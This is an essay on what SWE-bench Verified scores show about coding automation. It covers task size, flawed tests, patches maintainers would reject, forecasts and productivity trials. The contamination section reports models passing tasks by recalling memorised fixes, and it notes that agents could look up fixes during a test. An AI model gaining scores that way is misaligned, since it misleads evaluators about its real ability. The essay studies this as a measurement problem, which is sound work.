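# Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of what SWE-bench Verified scores imply about coding automation

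## What kind of work the tasks contain

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks that AI companies and researchers use to measure how well models write software. Each task gives a model an issue (a bug report or change request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a patch that passes tests it cannot see. The size and purpose of these patches strongly affect how much we can infer about software engineering from a high score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that most of the tasks are small, clearly described bug fixes in well-known code.

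### Size

OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having software developers screen tasks from a larger collection. These annotators checked each task for fairness and estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), they put 196 of the 500 tasks under 15 minutes and only 45 over an hour. Brand and Denain compared these estimates with the gold patches, the human-written changes that originally resolved the issues, and found that tasks with longer estimates tended to have larger patches.

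| Rated time | Tasks | Average changed lines | Assumed time per task | Total at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 | 7.5 minutes | 24.5 hours |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 | 37.5 minutes | 161.9 hours |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 2.5 hours | 105 hours |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – | 6 hours | 18 hours |

Line counts are a crude guide to effort, since finding the faulty line in a large project can take far longer than changing it. Still, these edits are small. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an average of about 17 changed lines in the gold patches it sampled for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which is consistent with Epoch's figures.

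A model that solved every task rated under an hour and failed all the others would score 455 out of 500, or 91%. At the assumed times in the table, the whole benchmark contains about 309 hours of work, and the 45 failed tasks account for 123 of them, or 40%. The assumed times are mid-range guesses, not measurements, with an arbitrary six hours for the open-ended band. They only illustrate that the score is the share of tasks solved, regardless of how much work each one contains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), an earlier METR paper, uses midpoints of 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes, which would make the share 43%.

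METR also checked six of the ratings by timing its engineers on the tasks. Four fixes rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two tasks rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. The annotators' ratings assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, and METR cautions that they probably understate the time for someone without that context. Brand and Denain accept that the ratings look optimistic, but point out that six tasks are about 1% of the benchmark and that METR does not specify how well its engineers knew the projects.

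The timings also affect the worked example. If every task in the shortest band took 33 minutes, the geometric mean for METR's four tasks, and METR's other midpoints stayed the same, the longer tasks would make up 31% of the work instead of 43%. But tasks in the shortest band would then take longer than those in the band above, which can't be right, so the middle ratings would probably have to rise too. Four tasks are too few to show by how much. "Under an hour" is best read as the time a task takes an engineer who knows the project.

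The order of the bands seems more reliable than their time estimates. Vals AI, a benchmarking firm, breaks down its *SWE-bench Verified* results by band (with slightly different counts, 194 and 261 tasks in the two shortest). GPT-5, which scored 69% overall, solved 84% of the shortest tasks, 65% of the next group and 26% of those rated at one to four hours. So in 2025 the overall score didn't show a steep drop on longer tasks, much as Epoch feared.

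That slope has since nearly disappeared. Claude Opus 5, which led the same leaderboard in September 2026 with 97%, solved 98%, 97% and 90% of the tasks in those three bands, and all three of the longest tasks. Even GLM 5.3 Flash, whose 92% is close to the score in the example, solved 83% of the one-to-four-hour tasks. No current model near 91% fails the way the hypothetical model in the example does. The objection still holds in that the benchmark has few long tasks, with only 42 that take one to four hours and three that take longer.

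### Bug fixes, and how the screening favoured them

Epoch took its breakdown of task types from *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon researchers who had a language model categorise each issue using its text and gold patch. The model labelled 87.2% of SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, 8.6% as feature requests and 4.0% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The average task modifies 1.2 files, and 77.6% of tasks involve changes only to functions, not classes. The line between a bug and a missing feature is often a matter of judgement, so the percentages are approximate, but a few misjudged cases would not change the finding that most tasks are bug fixes.

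OpenAI picked the 500 Verified tasks from a larger collection, the original SWE-bench. By the same method, 75.5% of the original tasks are bug fixes and 18.4% are feature requests. Screening cut the share of feature requests by more than half. It also raised the share of tasks that annotators rated as taking under an hour, from 77.8% to 91%.

According to Brand and Denain, two filters shaped the tasks. SWE-bench uses only merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) that also changed the project's tests, which already favours small, isolated bugs. Human screening then removed issues with an unclear scope, including some that an engineer could have resolved with a little more context.

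By a rough estimate from OpenAI's figures, tasks rated over an hour were about a third as likely as shorter ones to survive its screening, though OpenAI wasn't trying to make the benchmark easier. It kept as many of the surviving long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random from what survived. But the screening removed a task if any one of its three annotators saw a serious fault in the issue or the tests, which eliminated 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks screened. About 377 of the 1,699 were rated over an hour, and 45 of those, or 12%, made it into the final set. Around 540 tasks survived in all, so nearly 500 of the roughly 1,320 shorter ones did, or 37%. A gap like this is expected, since a bigger change leaves more room for the tests to check something that the issue never mentions.

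After the screening, GPT-4o's results also improved within individual difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest. Replacing hard tasks with easy ones would not by itself raise scores within a band, so the screening did remove tasks that no model could fairly pass. It probably also removed a good deal of ordinary, loosely specified engineering work. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous".

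### When the issue suggests the fix

For some of these tasks, the issue text already contains much of the solution. Brand and Denain give an example from sympy, a mathematics library, in which the issue proposed a fix close to the one the project adopted. The annotators estimated that the task would take under 15 minutes, and the merged fix changed five lines.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) treat it as a defect when the issue or the discussion under it sets out the solution, and they call this "solution leak". They examined the patches that passed the hidden tests when GPT-4 ran in SWE-agent, a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools). On SWE-bench Verified, 37 of the 112 passes, or 33%, were on tasks with such a leak. They argue that a model that copies a solution it was given isn't demonstrating problem solving. Brand and Denain disagree. They think a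 benchmark of real issues should contain some suggested fixes, because open-source users often offer them and many projects ask for them in their issue templates.

Part of the disagreement is about what the model gets to read. Aleithan and colleagues count solutions found in either the issue or its GitHub comments, because they say models receive both. OpenAI and Epoch describe a set-up in which the model receives only the issue. The figure of a third is therefore probably too high for an ordinary run, but it can't be corrected from the published count, which combines the two sources.

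Whether it matters that an issue suggests a fix depends on what the score is meant to show. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that keeping the suggestions may be valid if the issues in a team's real workload are equally explicit, but that they change the task if the claim is that a model can infer fixes from ordinary bug reports. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes repairs to a later benchmark, sets a workable rule that instructions must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference patch achieves it. The automated checks used in that repair often over-reported leaks. Of the 45 tasks whose flags the engineers rejected outright, 26 had a flag for solution leakage.

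Epoch seems right that suggested fixes are realistic, but they reduce the model's work. When the person reporting a bug has already diagnosed it, the model only has to find the relevant code and edit it, which makes a five-line task even smaller.

### Twelve projects, and mostly one

The tasks also come from a narrow range of code. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. Django, sympy, sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn together account for over 80%, while the five smallest projects contribute about 8%. A model that improves by ten points only on Django issues gains almost five points overall.

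The code is also old. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some are as much as 12 years old. Brand and Denain mention one from 2019 about moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3. They grant that plenty of companies run old software and that the fixes they checked use features that still work. But they object that the selection misses newer practices, such as writing type hints, that have become more common among Python programmers.

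Epoch AI cautiously predicted from this that the benchmark might be easier for models than equally complex code they haven't seen, which is what most software engineers work on. Models have almost certainly trained on these projects and know their structure and conventions, apart from any solutions they may have memorised. The argument rested largely on plausibility in June 2025, but by late 2026 there were results to test it against.

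### Does the skill carry over to other code?

The most encouraging results come from SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with larger tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) excluded edits of one to ten lines, and its reference solutions average 107 lines. The typical solution is shorter. Raykar (2025), on a consultancy's blog, gives a median of 55 lines, usually spread over about four files. That is still several times the size of a SWE-bench Verified patch. The public tasks come from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that models' scores on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

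Dan and colleagues then repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks, mostly because of faults in the instructions or the grading. With internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Bigger patches and other languages evidently don't give current models much trouble. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of these tasks, compared with the 80.0% Vals AI measured for it on SWE-bench Verified, though the two runs may have used different settings. Complete instructions and sound grading seem to affect scores at least as much as patch length does.

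However, SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't test Epoch's point about unfamiliar code. Its projects are public, the fixes predate the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking internet access doesn't prevent a model from recalling what it memorised in training.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Engineers wrote its 100 change requests for codebases they knew, across 87 projects and 11 languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% with partial credit. Only 26.6% of its runs earned full marks, which is the fairer figure to compare with a pass-or-fail benchmark. The scores are low partly because the team picked the final 100 tasks for being difficult for current frontier models. Nearly all the code is again public, so although the requested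 changes were new, the projects were probably in the models' training data.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on private company code. The firm licensed production codebases from businesses, set ten tasks on them, and ran each model eight times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. One task is to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a price from an outside tax service, some customers are exempt, and the system has to report each sale back to the tax service after payment. The agent must work out how the existing code handles all this and make it work with test versions of the outside services. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified.

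The test has only ten tasks, so a single task that a model always solves or never solves moves its score by ten points. Specific Labs is also a vendor, and it selected the code, set the tasks and ran the test itself. Even so, the gap for individual models is hard to attribute to noise.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, from Vals AI | SWE-Bench Pro V2, from Dan and colleagues | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with full marks, from Vrdoljak and colleagues | Real-SWE, from Specific Labs |
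|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 99.1% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 96.9% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 94.9% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | 95.6% | – | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | – | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | 97.5% | – | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 95.5% | – | 16.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.2% on Real-SWE. Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed it by 16 points on SWE-bench Verified but led it by 15 on Real-SWE. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so the ranking could easily change, but these results give no evidence that a SWE-bench Verified score predicts which model will best handle a company's own code.

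Too many other things change at once for the last column to prove that Epoch was right about familiarity. Real-SWE has vaguer instructions, outside services and business rules that an agent has to discover, and each model runs in a different scaffold from the one Vals AI used. Models can also evidently fall well short on code they have probably seen. Full marks are rare on ExpertCrowd-SWE too, even though almost all of its code is public. The best basic solve rate is 61.8% on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which takes feature requests and hard-to-trace bugs from 12 open-source projects and words them the way a colleague might.

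The original SWE-Bench Pro offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison because it has both public and private tasks. The private set has 276 tasks from 18 startups' proprietary codebases, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. Morph, a vendor that tracks these leaderboards, lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. This evidence is thin, since it covers one model, the figures are second-hand, the tasks predate the repairs, and the two sets may not be equally hard. Taken at face value, though, the ten-point drop is far smaller than the one from SWE-Bench Pro V2 to Real-SWE. Unfamiliar code probably lowers models' scores, as Epoch expected, but the size of the required code change and the amount of detail missing from the instructions seem to explain more of the difference.

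## How far a passing score can be trusted

The hidden tests come from each project's own test suite. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing. A patch may fix the issue and still fail these tests, or pass them even though a maintainer, who decides which changes a project merges, would send it back. A model may also pass because the fix was in its training data.

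### Tests that reject correct work

In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are wrong, ambiguous or unfairly graded. They found 85 tasks, 17% of the benchmark, that none of the top five submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They read 40 of those and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 30 are invalid, which is 6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. (Their text switches from 85 unsolved tasks to 80 partway through, but the answer rounds to 6% either way.) They assumed the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which brought the total to 10%.

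The 35% was meant as an upper bound, and the judging was strict. For example, one task counted as invalid because its issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. The figure is also probably too high for tasks that somebody had solved, since those can't be impossible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit, done to find out why the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, and another team rechecked any faults they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

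In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accept only one particular implementation. OpenAI calls such tests narrow and gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that handles type hints correctly with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check anything. About 26 other tasks have tests that are too wide. In a sympy task, the issue describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests cover them all.

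The two reviews drew on pools of about the same size. Epoch's 10% estimate implies roughly 50 invalid tasks among some 140 that few or no submissions solved, while OpenAI found 82 among 138. So they disagree mainly about how often a hard task is faulty. OpenAI's figure seems more reliable, because it used more reviewers and they read every task in the pool. But more reviewers also means more chances for someone to object, and OpenAI's standard, that a fault made the task "extremely difficult or impossible", can include tasks that a model could still pass with a good guess.

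METR found a much lower figure. It showed maintainers 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher figure, because a task with an unfair test can still receive bad patches, which a maintainer would reject too. METR didn't choose the patches at random, and with only 27 issues the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The patches came from models released in 2024 and 2025, which had many genuine failures. For a model that fails only a few tasks, unfair tests probably explain a larger share of the failures.

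The number of flawed tasks matters most for scores near the top of the scale. If no model could pass the 82 tasks OpenAI found flawed, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Epoch's error rate would put that limit between 90% and 95%. In a later review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI reported that at least one model in its runs had solved 87% of the tasks, and doubted that flawed questions had held the best scores to about 80%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97% in Vals AI's run, failing just 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

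A model that passes a test rated unfair may have guessed a detail that the issue left out. For example, `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets an annotation, so a model that knows pylint's style might guess it. The model may also remember the fix, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh on the task. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Because models can pass these tests, the flaws don't cap the score, but they do make high scores hard to interpret. Above a threshold somewhere between 84% and 95%, a model can gain points only by matching unstated details. A two-point gap between models at that level is very weak evidence that one is the better programmer. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website, though it still quotes its original estimate of 5% to 10%.

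### Patches that pass but wouldn't be merged

The tests check only part of how a patch behaves. Brand and Denain noted that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can pass and still break something elsewhere. They warned that this might make scores too high. In a 2026 study, METR estimated how much lower scores would be if maintainers decided which patches pass.

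METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches written by four Claude models and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark. 265 of the patches had passed the tests, and the other 31 were the failures described above. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

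Reviewers' decisions vary, so METR also included 47 gold patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best achievable result and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

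The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. Merging is partly a matter of taste, and a project's standards can change. But the maintainers rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor issues. METR therefore tried counting a patch as good if it was more than 80% of the way there, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The gap appears in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, although the pytest figure depends on a single maintainer.

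How much this damages the benchmark depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. Poor style is a much smaller problem than a bug the tests missed, since an editor can often fix it quickly. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the issue despite passing the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing at the core task. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

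It is much less clear whether the gap between test scores and scores based on maintainers' decisions is growing. The maintainer-based scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it reversed. METR calls this weak evidence, which seems right.

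METR also doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. A team that reviews an agent's work and sends it back for changes should therefore get more usable patches than these results imply. The gap matters most for a reader who takes a 60% score to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues on its own.

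The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Evidence on later models comes from different kinds of task, with AI judges instead of maintainers. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on refactoring. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks on tests alone, but pass rates on the required quality checks were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. The better models often left the structural work unfinished, for instance by not removing old definitions.

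Senior SWE-Bench shows how much the choice of standard can affect a ranking. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 on the basic solve rate, 56.8% to 46.5%. But Fable 5 led 29.1% to 15.9% on the "tasteful" rate, which also counts design preferences and a judge's view of the code's taste. Later that month Snorkel AI (2026) revised the benchmark, and GPT-5.5's tasteful rate rose to 29.5%. The model was the same, so the revision or the run settings must account for the increase. Judgements of quality evidently detect something that tests miss, but the exact size of the gap deserves little confidence.

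### Fixes the model may remember

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Brand and Denain rated the risk of it as high because the issues and their fixes are public and the original SWE-bench dates from October 2023. OpenAI later tested how much of this material models could reproduce.

OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get task details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with 15 turns per task to vary its approach. All three reproduced gold patches or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini, given only the ID of a Django task, returned the corrected rule for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

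Ordinary runs also showed signs of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. But its published examples don't show how often recall occurs or how many points it adds to a score.

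Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *BenchChecker*. They first test whether a model trained on a given project. They take snippets that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere, show the model the code leading up to that word, and count how often the model supplies the word. Then they check whether each task's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, they presume the model saw it. The remaining tasks, whose fixes had mostly disappeared from the code by then, form a "clean" set.

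For the ten best submissions as of October 2025, success rates on the clean tasks were 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, than on the whole benchmark. Among tasks rated at one to four hours, the drop was 20% to 29%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. That is possible, but each submission had only 21 or 25 clean tasks in that band, and these were largely the same across submissions, so the ten similar drops are much weaker evidence than they appear.

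Differences in task difficulty also affect the overall drop. Tasks of one to four hours make up about 14% of the clean set but 8% of the full benchmark, so a model would tend to score lower on the clean set even if it remembered nothing. The last column below corrects for this by applying each model's success rate on clean tasks at each difficulty level to the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, using Wu and colleagues' counts for each model's best submission.

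| Model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

After the adjustment, the gap is about seven points for GPT-4 and between one and four for the 2025 models. Memorization may not explain all of it, because fixes that were later rewritten may have been harder to begin with. But a model could also have seen a "clean" fix in an older copy of the code or in a discussion of the issue, which would make the gap smaller than the true effect of memorization.

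Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, object that talk of contamination often confuses exposure to the answer in training with other ways an agent can get it. An agent might look up the fix during the test, or the test set-up might accidentally reveal it. Looking up the fix isn't hard, since 7 of the 40 web searches they ran on 20 tasks led directly to it and another 23 led to part of it. Epoch AI blocks such lookups by cutting off network access and deleting any project history later than the issue.

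Yang and colleagues looked for the effects of training exposure by pairing benchmark tasks with bug fixes that aren't in SWE-bench but come from the same projects and are similar in date and size. The models saw only the project's name and the issue text and had to name the files that needed changing. After the team removed pairs in which an issue revealed the file, 100 remained. GPT-4.1 had a correct file among its three guesses on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for that ten-point gap runs from −3 to 23 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was seven points, with an interval from −7 to 21.

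A second experiment asked the models to reproduce the fixes, but the automatic scorer identified only one of the five reproductions that human reviewers had confirmed, so Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Their comparison tasks are also public, so the design can only detect memory of the benchmark beyond general familiarity with the project. It does not establish whether exposure has raised any model's score.

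OpenAI's examples are still hard to explain unless the models had memorized some answers. Memorization probably added a few points to the overall scores of models from 2025, though the benefit could be close to zero. These estimates don't carry over easily to the models that now score above 95%, because those models must be passing many of the tasks with unfair tests, where memorization would help most.

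Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still covers SWE-bench Verified, despite OpenAI's appeal. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) reports a score of 96.0%, a point below Vals AI's result. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, three months after OpenAI published its audit. So even OpenAI's explanation of the `get_annotation` problem was online in time for training, though that doesn't show the model learned it.

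Anthropic screened an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for memorised patches. A Claude model estimated how likely each patch was to have come from memory, and Anthropic filtered out those that scored above a threshold. According to *Section 6*, a set of online notes on that model's system card, the SWE-bench pass rate stayed stable as the threshold changed. This is reasonable evidence that wholesale copying doesn't explain high scores. The screen would probably be worse at catching patches in which only one detail, such as a parameter name, was memorised, and that detail can be enough to pass a task with a narrow test.

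## From a benchmark score to a forecast of coding automation

Forecasters use SWE-bench Verified to predict when models will reach a given score and how much engineering work AI will take over once they do. Brand and Denain addressed only the second question. They thought saturation, when scores are too high to separate the best models, would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Engineers could then concentrate on system design, new features and creative problem solving, which the benchmark mostly leaves out. This claim is far narrower than the prediction by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that coding would be largely automated in 2025.

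### When models would reach the score

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The actual best was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey of 421 people was also too high, at 88% for the end of 2025, when the best score was 80.9%. By September 2026 the leading model scored 97%, so models passed 85% between six and fifteen months later than *AI 2027* predicted.

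The same survey respondents greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of this error to the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based partly on old data. But the fastest growth that many respondents assumed was a tripling in a year, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. *AI 2027* erred in the same directions, but its revenue error was smaller. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.

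In 2025, SWE-bench scores were lower than expected, but the companies earned almost twice the forecast revenue. If the score closely tracked how useful models are, revenue should have been lower than expected too. This is only one year of data, and the companies also sell products that have little to do with coding. Still, anyone who cut their estimate of AI's commercial impact in 2025 because of the low scores would have moved it in the wrong direction.

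People can also agree about future scores and disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031 when Epoch AI compared his views with those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference is that Erdil considers benchmarks a less meaningful measure of progress. In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. So we can't use a good record of predicting scores to decide whether Lifland or Erdil is right, because that depends on what models can do outside the benchmark.

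### How the choice of tasks changes the date

METR's time horizon is a way to turn benchmark results into dates. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For each model, METR fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The horizon is h, because p = 1/2 when t = h.

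In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR applied this method to its own suite of 170 tasks and to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons doubled about three times as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on its own suite. This difference affects forecasts of when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. Starting from a horizon of one hour, that takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. The table also includes an estimate for 2025 from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt explains why he now expects faster AI progress.

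| Trend | Doubling time | Time from one hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 50 months |
| METR's tasks, 2024 models only | 143 days | 35 months |
| METR's tasks, during 2025 | about 3.5 months | 26 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | 17 months |

Part of the gap comes from comparing different periods, but using only 2024 models for METR's tasks still leaves a twofold difference. METR thinks the annotators' time ratings may explain this difference. If the ratings are too short for the easiest tasks, they understate the horizons of weak models, which solve little else. They understate the horizons of stronger models less, so progress looks faster than it was.

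METR's figures for individual models fit this explanation. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, an OpenAI model released about a year later, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. Horizons therefore grew less than fivefold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The four short tasks that METR timed took about eight times as long as it had assumed, which is close to the sevenfold gap between GPT-4's two horizons. Inaccurate ratings probably contributed a lot to the 17-month figure.

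The slower trend, METR's seven-month doubling time, was also a poor guide. It came from better measurements, but someone who extrapolated it in March 2025 would have underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the year's doubling time on METR's tasks was around 135 days, and his later estimate was even shorter.

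The length of a task also depends on whose time is measured. On some of METR's internal pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 28 months at one doubling every seven months. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "one-month" horizon may therefore cover only a few days' work for an engineer who knows the codebase.

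METR also scored its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing conditions or unstated requirements. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that a rate of improvement can carry over to harder conditions even if performance is lower there. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

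### Whether AI tools save engineers time

A model could do well on the benchmark and still not help an engineer who already knows the code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR with a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

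The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was solving 62% to 70% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on its scaffold. Like the benchmark's tasks, the trial's were issues in popular open-source projects, so the trial is about as close to the benchmark as everyday work gets. But the benchmark doesn't count the time a person spends writing prompts, waiting, and checking or fixing the model's output. The developers also had to meet their projects' standards, and many patches that pass the benchmark's tests wouldn't meet them. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial's result may not hold for less experienced developers, other kinds of project or later models.

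METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change.

Both figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier. It believes that by early 2026 AI was speeding developers up, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The slowdown from early 2025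 therefore no longer describes current tools, but it is still good evidence that a score of 60% or 70% did not by itself imply a productivity gain, and that developers can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

### Large tasks that are easy to check

Brand and Denain expected small fixes to be automated first and people to keep doing the larger and more creative work. Models have since completed some very large jobs, which makes that division look too simple.

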